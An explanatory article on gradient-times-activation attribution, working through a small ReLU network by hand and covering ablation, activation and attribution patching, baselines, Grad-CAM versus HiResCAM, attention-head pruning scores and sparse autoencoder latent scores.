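# Gradient-times-activation attribution in neural networks and its invariances

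## Networks, gradients and the question an attribution score answers

Gradient-times-activation attribution is a family of methods for scoring parts of a trained neural network by how much each matters to a chosen output. A part's score is its value on a given input multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that value. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these scores to highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's output or to choose a few components of a language model to study more closely. The scores take little compute, since one forward and one backward pass through the network produce all of them. They are easy to misread, partly because "how much it matters" can mean several things, and partly because the parts of two networks that compute the same function may get different scores.

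### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its argument when the argument is positive and zero otherwise. The number a neuron produces on a given input is its activation. Training sets the weights and biases. After training, these stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

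Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons (hidden because they sit between input and output), one output, and every bias at zero:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = 2·h1 − h2 + 4·h3

On the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the sums inside the three ReLUs are 3, 3 and −1. The third ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the activations are 3, 3 and 0, and the output y is 3.

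Two more terms let us describe this network and a very large one in the same way. A unit is anything that receives a score, whether an input value, a neuron or a larger component. The target is the single number the scores are meant to explain, which here is y.

### The gradient, from one backward pass

The derivative of the target with respect to a unit is the rate at which the target changes when we change that unit's activation slightly and let everything downstream adjust. The gradient is the list of these derivatives. For the hidden neurons, they are 2, −1 and 4, which we can read directly from the formula for y.

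The chain rule gives the derivatives with respect to the inputs. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the derivative between any two units as a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the nonlinear functions it crosses. A ReLU has slope 1 where its argument is positive and 0 where it is negative, so derivatives pass through h1 and h2 but not h3. For x2, the path through h1 contributes 2·1 and the path through h2 contributes (−1)·(−1), so the derivative of y with respect to x2 is 3. For x1, the two open paths contribute 2·1 and (−1)·2, which cancel, so the derivative of y with respect to x1 is exactly 0.

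Backpropagation does this calculation without tracing every path separately. It starts at the target and moves back one layer at a time, carrying a single derivative for each unit, so one backward pass gives the derivatives for every input and hidden unit in the network. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the whole gradient of a function with one output takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many variables there are. This is called the cheap gradient principle, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces to an observation by Phil Wolfe. However, the backward pass needs the values from the forward pass, so the computer has to keep them in memory or recompute them.

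| Hidden unit | Sum inside the ReLU | Activation | Gradient of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| h2 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| h3 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The hidden units h1 and h2 tie for first when ranked by activation, and h3 comes last. When ranked by gradient size, h3 comes first, then h1, then h2. Both rankings are correct. The gradient of 4 for h3 is the derivative with respect to its activation after the ReLU, so it describes the effect of directly raising that activation from 0 to a small positive number. A tiny change to the inputs couldn't do this, because the sum inside h3's ReLU would first have to rise from −1 to above 0.

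### The same quantities in a transformer

Most current work on these scores concerns transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it.

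Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head forms a weighted mixture of information from various token positions and adds it to the stream at the current position, which is how information moves from one token to another. An MLP layer is a bank of ordinary neurons, like h1, h2 and h3, applied at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one number for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

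The definitions of unit, activation and target stay the same, except that an activation may now be a vector. A unit can be a head, a neuron, or the whole residual stream at one position. The target can be the logit of one token, the difference between two logits, a log-probability, or the training loss. The number of units does change. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and a full count of neuron activations includes each neuron once for every token in the prompt.

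### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can test directly whether a unit matters by ablating it. They set the unit to a baseline, a reference value that represents its absence, then rerun the rest of the network and record the change in the target. In the small network, setting x1 to zero lowers h1 to 1 and h2 to 0, raises h3 to 1, and changes the output from 3 to 6.

Zero is the simplest baseline, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the zero point is arbitrary and that zeroing an activation can take the model far outside its normal operating conditions, so that the output is partly noise. One alternative is the unit's mean activation over a set of inputs. Replacing the activation with this mean, called mean ablation, removes only the information that varies across the set, which is often what the researcher wants. For example, if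 all the inputs are English sentences of one form, mean ablation leaves generic grammar processing intact.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis, though these terms don't always mean quite the same thing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the value saved from the Louvre run. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that layer's output carries information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats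 the Colosseum run with the next unit patched instead.

What a patching experiment can find depends on the second prompt. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language of the text, but would reveal little about landmarks. In the small network, suppose the second input is x1 = 1, x2 = 2, which gives hidden activations of 3, 0 and 1 and an output of 10. Copying h3's value of 1 into the original run raises the output from 3 to 7, whereas ablating h3 to zero would have changed nothing, since it was already zero. Copying h1's value has no effect because h1 equals 3 on both inputs, so this result doesn't show that h1 is idle.

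The direction of patching also affects the result. Noising means patching activations from the altered prompt into the original run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising means patching activations from the original prompt into the altered run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If a behaviour requires both units A and B, noising either one destroys it, so noising identifies both, while denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either unit is sufficient on its own, denoising identifies both and noising identifies neither.

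Changing a unit's activation and rerunning the network is about as close as one can get to a ground truth for that unit's effect, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still describes activation patching as the usual way to identify the components behind a behaviour. However, every unit needs its own run of the network. Even for image classifiers, Ancona and colleagues report that removal-based methods can take up to hours for a single image. For language models, the time becomes prohibitive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a hundred forward passes a second, patching each of them once would take about ten months, and the result would hold for only one pair of prompts.

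Exact patching still takes a lot of compute despite better hardware, because models and datasets have also grown. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) limit themselves to 256 exact measurements in layers with up to tens of thousands of neurons, and estimate the rest. The estimates come from gradients, which Kramár and colleagues obtain for all units on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass.

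### Three questions inside "importance"

An estimate that takes little compute is useful only if it estimates the right quantity, and people who call a unit important may have any of three questions in mind.

The gradient measures exactly how sensitive the target is to small changes in the unit. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, warn that sensitivity explains a variation in the output and not the output itself. For a network that detects cars, it answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", but the person asking usually wants to know what makes it a car at all.

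A unit's contribution at its present value can differ greatly from the output's sensitivity to it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The coefficients are the right guide to where to put the next dollar, which would add $1.05 to the prediction in the first investment and $10 in the second. But if the person holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. The coefficients can't show this reversal because they are the same for every investor. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the corresponding behaviour in a regression experiment, where plain gradients consistently gave each variable with a linear effect a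 score of about one and so failed to reflect its effect on the particular prediction.

Ablation measures what would happen without the unit, once someone has chosen a baseline. In the investment model, removing the first investment lowers the prediction by $105,000, which is also that investment's contribution. The two match because the model is linear, and they can differ in nonlinear networks.

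Where a function flattens out, an input can have a gradient at or near zero even though removing it would change the output substantially. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, illustrates this with the function min(x, 5) at x = 8. The slope there is zero, yet replacing the 8 with a baseline of 0 lowers the value by 5. Something similar happens in a real image classifier that gives a photograph of a fireboat a score of nearly 1. As the pixels brighten from black to their true values, the score levels off by a fifth of full brightness, and the gradient near the actual photograph is tiny. In the small network, unit x1 has a gradient of 0, but removing it doubles the output.

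Contribution and removal are harder to tell apart, and I suspect they are the pair that

 people most often merge. They separate as soon as units overlap or depend on each other. If either of two units is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will find that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a milder form in language models, where "backup" attention heads become active when an ablation disables the head that normally does the job. They cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only the remaining 0.3. The inputs of the small network misbehave in a different way. With both inputs at zero the output is 0, so there is a total of 3 to account for. Removing x1 raises the output by 3 and removing x2 lowers it by 3, and no reading of those two numbers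 as shares adds up to 3.

The right question depends on the purpose. Ancona and colleagues consider sensitivity suited to tasks such as building adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to change the network's output. They hold that an explanation should normally give the effect of a feature's presence against a baseline. For a researcher looking for the components behind a language model's behaviour, measuring that effect means removing or patching units, with one run per unit. The gradient takes very little compute by comparison, but it measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the activation is an attempt to estimate the effect of removal with about as much compute as the gradient alone.

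## Gradient times activation as an estimate of removing a unit

Let a be a unit's activation on some input, and g the derivative of the target with respect to it. Moving the activation a short distance changes the target by about g times that distance. This is a first-order Taylor approximation: it replaces the curve of the target against the activation with the straight line that touches the curve at a. Removing the unit means moving its activation all the way from a to a baseline b. Following the line that far gives

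change in the target ≈ (b − a) · g

A unit's contribution is the target with the unit minus the target without it, so the sign flips:

contribution ≈ (a − b) · g

With a baseline of zero, the right-hand side is a · g, the gradient-times-activation score. When the unit is an input, this score is usually called gradient × input.

For the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the small network's hidden scores are 6, −3 and 0, and its input scores are 0 and 3. The table compares these scores with the effects of actually setting each hidden unit or input to zero.

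| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Score | Output after ablation | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| x2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| h1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| h2 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
| h3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Four of the five scores are exact. The scores for h1, h2 and h3 must be exact because y is a weighted sum of them, so the linear estimate matches the function. The score for x2 is exact because none of the three ReLUs switches on or off as x2 falls from 1 to 0, so the slope stays at 3.

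The score for x1 is wrong by 3. As x1 falls from 2 to 1, the output stays at 3, consistent with its gradient of 0. At x1 = 1, the input to h3's ReLU crosses zero and h3 switches on, so the output starts to rise by 4 for each unit x1 falls. At x1 = 0.5, h2 switches off, which slows the rise to 2 per unit, and the output reaches 6 when x1 reaches zero. If h3 had stayed off, the output would have ended at 2.

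Ancona and colleagues give an identity that shows where the error comes from. The true contribution of a single input equals its value times the average gradient along the path from zero to that value, with the other inputs fixed. For x1 the average gradient is −1.5, so the contribution is 2 · (−1.5) = −3. Gradient × input replaces the average with the gradient at the end of the path, and for one unit with a zero baseline this is the only source of error.

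### Origins in pruning and image classification

An early version of the estimate comes from pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or easier to understand. In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit. To avoid that, they imagined multiplying each unit's activation by a coefficient α, which leaves the unit unchanged at α = 1 and removes it at α = 0. Extrapolating linearly from the slope of the error at α = 1 to α = 0 gives a relevance of about −∂E/∂α, where E is the error.

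By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α is the unit's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation, computed with the gate α fixed at 1. The unit's relevance is therefore the gradient-times-activation score with its sign reversed, so a useful unit, which lowers the error, has positive relevance.

One test of the estimate used a network with four inputs, of which only the first was needed. The connection weights were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and about 0, which mostly reflected how strongly each input correlated with the answer in the training data. The first input was important and the others had almost no importance, whether measured by actually removing each input or by the estimate.

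Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the same product from a Taylor expansion and used its absolute value to prune image classifiers. They removed feature maps, the grids of activations that single filters produce as they slide across an image. An older pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage, treats the first-order term as zero and relies on the second-order term. After enough training, the gradient of the loss averages to roughly zero, and so does the signed score. Molchanov and colleagues argued for keeping the first-order term because the score still varies from example to example and the average of its absolute value is informative. Their method was 30 times faster to compute than their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage, though they acknowledged that a better implementation of the older method might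 be only 50% slower than theirs.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) introduced the product for inputs in *Not Just a Black Box*. They reported that multiplying the gradient by the input greatly improved saliency maps, which shade each pixel by its score, and they identified the product as the Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The better-looking maps are weak evidence that the scores are right, because the multiplication copies the image into the map. Ancona and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the added sharpness comes from the image itself.

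Shrikumar and colleagues also showed that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduces to gradient × input in ReLU networks, provided that each neuron's bias counts as part of its sum. LRP starts from the output's value and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the neuron's sum. In the small network, the output of 3 divides into 6 for h1 and −3 for h2. Since x1 added 2 of the 3 in h1, it receives 4 of the 6, and x2 receives 2. In h2, x1 added 4 and x2 added −1, so they receive −4 and 1. The totals are 0 for x1 and 3 for x2, the same as before. The two methods agree in general because each neuron's activation appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor and cancels, leaving only the weights that make up the gradient.

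Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which describes work done at Anthropic in February and March 2022, applies the estimate to activation patching in language models. In activation patching, the baseline is the unit's value on a second prompt.

### What the estimate assumes

For the estimate to be exact, the slope has to stay constant between the activation and the baseline. Molchanov and colleagues write out the term they neglect when it doesn't, which is half the square of the activation times the second derivative at some point between the two. They drop it mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because ReLUs tend to make it small. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the estimate can be wrong even where the second derivative is zero. A ReLU network's output consists of linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the whole error comes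 from the joints, where the second derivative doesn't exist. The second derivative of y with respect to x1 is zero at x1 = 2, but the estimate for x1 is still wrong by 3.

Gradient times activation can miss an effect completely when a ReLU is inactive. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a network has two inputs, both at −1, and an output of 0.1. Setting both inputs to zero would raise the output to 0.5, but the ReLU between the inputs and the output is inactive, so both gradients, and therefore both scores, are zero.

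The target can also be flat. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units on a rule with one exception. One unit handled the rule, which covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the other handled the exception. When the target was the absolute error, the estimated relevances were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error they were 0.029 and 0.033, which is the wrong order. The squared error flattens out as the output approaches the right answer. The network had learned the 15 ordinary cases best, so their gradients had almost vanished, even though the network would have failed on those cases without the rule unit.

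The estimate is too small when a change moves the network from a flat region into a steep one, and the researcher may then overlook the unit. It is too large when the change goes from steep to flat. Nanda considers overestimates much less harmful, since anyone who checks the highest-ranked units with real interventions will discover the error.

A second assumption is that the baseline represents the unit's absence. The formula accepts any b, but the result is the unit's contribution only if b means the unit is missing. Ancona and colleagues point out that deleting a feature from a trained network requires retraining it, so some ordinary value has to stand in for "missing". A feature that has that value then looks the same as a missing one. If black pixels have the value zero, for example, they all score zero, even where they form the cat in a photograph of a black cat.

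The formula also estimates the effect of changing one unit at a time, because a partial derivative holds the other units in the layer fixed. With the small network's second input, x1 = 1, x2 = 2, as the baseline, the scores are (2 − 1) · 0 = 0 for x1 and (1 − 2) · 3 = −3 for x2. Both are exact, since changing x1 alone to 1 leaves the output at 3 and changing x2 alone to 2 raises it to 6. But changing both raises the output to 10, a rise of 7, while the scores sum to −3, which corresponds to a rise of only 3. The other 4 comes from h3, which switches on only when both inputs change.

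Replacing the gradient with exact ablation wouldn't help here, because the estimates for the two single changes were already exact. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare, including gradient × input and one-at-a-time removal, can predict the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model is linear. These methods give each feature a single number, which can't represent how features interact.

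Another problem with adding scores across layers is that some of the effect of x2 passes through h1, so a sum that includes both scores counts that part twice. Nanda notes that in a transformer, the scores of all the heads in layer 7 add up to the score of that attention layer, but the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added this way.

Pruning avoids the problem by removing one unit, retraining and then recomputing the scores. A single list of scores for a trained network lacks this correction. Mozer and Smolensky used pruning to cut a network from seven inputs to two on a task where only certain pairs of inputs were sufficient. It found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas removing inputs at random would have succeeded 9.5% of the time.

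### Compared with the gradient or the activation alone

A unit gets a large score only if it is active on this input and has a nonzero gradient, meaning that a small change in its activation would change the target.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) illustrates a problem with using the gradient alone. When a GoogleNet image classifier was tested on a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay outside the camera. Those pixels might still have mattered to the network, so the researchers set the areas to the left of the camera and above it to zero and computed the gradients again. Most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera. Gradient × input gives any pixel with a value of zero a score of zero, regardless of its gradient.

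Activation alone has the opposite weakness. Attention heads often attend strongly to tokens that are irrelevant to the behaviour under study. Nanda multiplied each attention weight, the share of a head's attention that goes to one token, by its gradient, and found that many of these tokens then scored low because their gradients were low. In the small network, h1 and h2 both have an activation of 3, but their gradient-times-activation scores are 6 and −3, which differ in both size and sign.

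Multiplying also discards information. Both x1 and h3 score zero, but x1 has a nonzero value and zero gradient, while h3 has zero activation and the steepest gradient in its layer. The two factors are worth keeping next to the product because they distinguish these cases and take no extra computation.

### Choosing a baseline

Zero is the usual baseline, and plain gradient × input uses it implicitly. Ancona and colleagues partly defend this choice. If a network has no biases and its nonlinear functions all pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero, so zero is neutral in that sense. They observe that the output is often close to zero even with biases, and call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

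The meaning of a zero input depends on how the data are encoded. In one set of experiments on handwritten digits, the background has the value −1 and the pen strokes 1, so setting a pixel to zero turns it mid-grey. The DNA models that Shrikumar and colleagues studied have four inputs at each position, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the rest. Gradient × input at each position is therefore the gradient for the letter that is present, and the baseline it implies is a position with no letter, which never occurs in real data. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares activations with their values on a reference input. For this method, they adjusted the first layer's weights and biases so that an all-zero input had the same effect on that layer as the average of the four letters, which changed the meaning of zero without changing the network's output on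 any real sequence.

For hidden units, the mean activation over a set of inputs is often a better baseline. Mozer and Smolensky point out that a unit with nearly constant activity could be replaced by a bias in the next layer. A zero baseline can still give such a unit a very large score, because deleting it without adding the bias would harm the network's performance, while a mean baseline gives it a score near zero. The right baseline depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the network needs to work at all or what makes its output differ between inputs.

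The small network is an example of how much the answers can differ. Its hidden activations are 3, 3 and 0 on the original input and 3, 0 and 1 on the second.

| Hidden unit | Score, zero baseline | Score, mean of the two inputs | Score, second input as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| h3 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

With the zero baseline, h1 has the largest score by magnitude and h3 the smallest, and the order reverses with either of the other two baselines. Because y is linear in the hidden units, all nine scores exactly match the effects of the corresponding interventions, so the reversal is not due to approximation error. A published ranking is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't name its baseline, even if the gradient estimate is perfect.

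The choice of baseline also affects the estimate's accuracy in nonlinear networks. The further the baseline is from the activation, the more the slope can change between them. A value from a similar prompt will often be closer to the activation than zero is.

### Attribution patching

Taking b from another prompt turns the formula into an estimate of activation patching, and the name for this estimate is attribution patching. Nanda demonstrates it on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The altered prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the right continuation changes from Mary to John. The target is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. For each unit, the estimated effect of copying its original activation into the altered run is

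(activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) · gradient on the altered prompt

If the unit is a vector, such as a head's output, the products for its separate entries are added together.

The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch. Nanda patches from the original prompt into the altered one, so the gradient comes from the altered run. Kramár and colleagues patch in the other direction and take the gradient from the original run. Nanda notes that the patched-in activation could equally be zero or a mean, as long as the gradient comes from a sensible run.

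As in activation patching, units that have the same activation on both prompts score exactly zero, however much the model depends on them. This includes every unit at the token positions before the changed word. By contrast, Nanda's scores for attention weights, which use only one prompt and an implicit baseline of zero, also seemed to pick up more general abilities, such as working out that a name should come next. The single-prompt version is easier to apply because it doesn't require constructing a matched pair of prompts, but its scores mix the behaviour of interest with everything else the model is doing.

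Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. After that, each unit needs only a subtraction, some multiplications and a sum. A zero baseline saves one forward pass, and a mean baseline needs averages that a researcher can compute once and reuse. A different target needs a new backward pass, and averaging over many pairs of prompts requires repeating the whole procedure for each pair.

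Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, with 48 layers. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, which makes it about 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch only the important heads at individual positions.

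Kramár and colleagues, like Nanda, recommend using the estimate to choose which units to actually patch. They sort units by the absolute value of the estimate, then run activation patching from the top of the list down. This corrects scores that are too high, but it may never reach a unit whose score is far too low. With a zero baseline, the same procedure would rank x1 tied for last among the small network's inputs and hidden units, although ablating x1 changes the output by 3.

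## Scores for channels, attention heads and learned features

A hidden neuron in the small network holds one number, so its score is a single product. Most units that researchers score hold many numbers. A channel in an image classifier has a value at every position in the image, an attention head outputs a vector at every token, and a learned feature corresponds to a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers therefore have to decide how to combine these activations and gradients into one score.

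*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes an intervention as an edit, a vector Δ added to the activation vector. By a first-order Taylor approximation, the edit changes the target by Δ · g, where g is the gradient with respect to the full activation vector and Δ · g is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Removing a unit is one kind of edit, and the unit's score is the estimated change with the sign reversed. The formula for the score therefore follows once the researcher specifies exactly how removing the unit changes the activation vector.

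### Image channels: multiply first or average first

Setting a channel to zero subtracts its activation at every position, so its estimated contribution is the sum over positions of activation times gradient. The pruning criterion of Molchanov and colleagues divides this sum by the number of positions M and drops the sign:

channel score = | (1/M) · Σ activation · gradient |

Molchanov and colleagues compute the score for each example separately and then average over examples. Dividing by M, the number of entries in a feature map, doesn't affect comparisons within a layer, where all the maps have the same size, but it lowers the scores of layers with large maps. They also divide each score by the L2 norm of all the scores in its layer. This cancels the division by M, but it also removes any real difference in importance between layers.

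Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is a widely used method for showing which regions of an image influence a classifier's output. It takes the gradient of a class score with respect to the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions in each channel, which gives one weight per channel. It then multiplies each channel's activation at a position by that channel's weight and sums over channels to get the heat map's value there. A final ReLU removes negative values so that the map shows only regions that count in favour of the class.

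The averaged gradient is proportional to the effect of raising the channel by the same small amount at every position. But multiplying it by the activations estimates the effect of removing them only if the gradient is about the same at every position, or at least unrelated to where the channel is active.

The small network shows what can go wrong otherwise. If h2 and h3 were one channel's values at the left and right positions, their gradients, −1 and 4, would average to 1.5.

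| Position | Activation | Gradient | Activation × own gradient | Activation × average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (h2) | 3 | −1 | −3 | 4.5 |
| Right (h3) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −3 | 4.5 |

Setting both values to zero raises the output from 3 to 6, so the channel's true contribution is −3, which is also what multiplying first gives. Averaging first gives 4.5 and wrongly marks the left position as evidence for the output rather than against it. This happens because the steep gradient on the right, where the channel is inactive, raises the average gradient enough to flip the sign of the left position's score. In general, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of activation and gradient across positions, and averaging first discards the covariance. Here the average of the products is −1.5 and the product of the averages is 2.25, so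 the covariance is −3.75.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a heat map method that multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then sums over channels at each position. The pruning criterion uses the same products but sums them over positions.

When a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the convolutional activations plus a bias. The gradient with respect to each activation is its weight, so each product of activation and gradient is a term in that sum. The HiResCAM values, before any rescaling for display, therefore sum to the class score minus the bias. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights in a channel with their average, so its map no longer matches how the network computes the score.

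Grad-CAM generalises an older method, CAM, which requires a network that averages each channel over all positions just before its final layer. In such a network, every position in a channel has the same gradient, so the heat maps with and without gradient averaging are identical after rescaling. According to Draelos and Carin, this design is used in ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, which were among the most common image classifiers of the period. For networks with several fully connected layers at the end, Draelos and Carin prove nothing about either kind of heat map, since the gradient is no longer a fixed weight.

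The comparison used a ResNet and a DenseNet, modified so that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM would produce different heat maps, and a standard set of photographs with outlined objects. HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used was exactly zero for all 20 object classes, but this isn't an independent finding, because the proof defines those locations. Grad-CAM overlapped slightly more with the labelled object, averaging 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet. Crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger and smoother for most classes.

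Draelos and Carin argue against judging an explanation by how well it overlaps the object, since a model may recognise a boat by the water around it, and an accurate heat map would then highlight the water. This seems right, and it weakens one of the original arguments for Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM located objects better than plain gradients, with a top-1 error of 56.5% against 61.1% on one network. That result supports using Grad-CAM to find objects, but it does not show whether the network relied on the regions Grad-CAM highlights.

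### Attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied the output of each head by a mask variable ξ, just as Mozer and Smolensky had multiplied single neurons by α, so that ξ = 0 removes the head. The derivative of the loss L with respect to the mask, at ξ = 1, is

∂L/∂ξ = (head output) · (gradient of L with respect to head output)

Michel and colleagues note that their score is equivalent to the Taylor criterion for channels. The mask makes it easy to see the assumption behind the inner product, which is that all entries of the head's output shrink to zero in proportion.

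Suppose h1 and h2 are the two entries of one head's output. The output is (3, 3) and the gradient is (2, −1), so their inner product is 6 − 3 = 3. Multiplying both entries by ξ gives y = 6ξ − 3ξ = 3ξ, which has slope 3, and removing the head lowers y from 3 to 0. The 6 and the −3 should offset each other because removing the head removes both entries. Adding their absolute values would give 9, but removing the head changes y by only 3.

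An attention head produces a vector at every token, so its full output on a prompt is a matrix. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses the same score to prune transformers and writes it as a Frobenius inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the output matrix and its gradient and adds up the products. The result estimates the effect of removing the head at all tokens at once. To find where in the text the head matters, a researcher has to compute the sum separately for each token.

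Michel and colleagues, like Molchanov and colleagues, took the absolute value of each example's score before averaging. They then removed attention heads a tenth at a time, starting with the lowest scores. They could remove up to 20% of the heads from a translation model, and up to 40% from the language model BERT, with no noticeable drop in performance. Removing more made both models much worse.

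Ordering the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone was slower and gave worse results than ordering them by the gradient score. This is surprising, because the score is supposed to approximate that effect. One possible reason is that the effect was measured as a change in overall translation quality or accuracy, so a head that helps on some sentences and hurts on others can look irrelevant. Removing one head at a time also can't detect heads that substitute for each other, but neither can the gradient score.

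*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adapted the head score for interpretability with three changes that turn it into attribution patching. The target could be any measure of the behaviour instead of the training loss. The baseline could be the head's output on an altered prompt instead of zero. The units included MLP outputs and each head's queries, keys and values, which are the vectors that determine what the head attends to and what it copies.

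The score depends only on a head's output and how the target responds to it. *Entropy Meets Importance* notes that a head focused sharply on a few tokens and one that spreads its attention widely can score about the same if their outputs are similar. For pruning, it proposes combining the score with a measure of how spread out the attention is.

### Learned features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason why researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features, called latents, from a large collection. Its encoder takes the activation vector a and gives each latent a value z, which is zero for most latents on most inputs. Its decoder holds a direction d for each latent and reassembles the vector:

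a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + bias + error

The error is the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

The score for a latent follows from the chain rule. If z changes by a small amount δ and everything else in the sum stays fixed, the activation vector moves by δd, and the target changes by δ(g · d). The derivative of the target with respect to z is therefore g · d, and the gradient-times-activation score is

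latent score = z · (g · d)

Setting the latent to zero corresponds to the edit −z·d, so this score is also the removal score from the general rule. With another baseline r, the first factor becomes z − r.

The gradient for a latent must be computed with everything else held fixed, including the error. Marks and colleagues explain that if the code instead recomputes the error as the activation vector minus the reconstruction, any change in a latent changes the reconstruction and the error by opposite amounts. These changes cancel, so every latent gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when computing gradients.

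A different formula uses only the decoder direction:

projection score = (a · d) · (g · d)

This score replaces the latent's value with the projection of the activation vector onto d. When d has length 1, the score estimates the effect of removing the activation vector's component along d, that is, of adding −(a · d)·d to the vector. It doesn't need an encoder, so d can come from any source, such as a linear classifier trained on the activations.

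The two formulas agree when the latent's direction is at right angles to everything else in the sum. SAE directions usually overlap because there are far more latents than dimensions, so a · d also includes parts of other latents, the bias and the error. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a latent's encoder weights as reading the activation vector to determine whether the latent is active, and its decoder direction as writing to the vector. The projection formula uses the decoder direction for both reading and writing.

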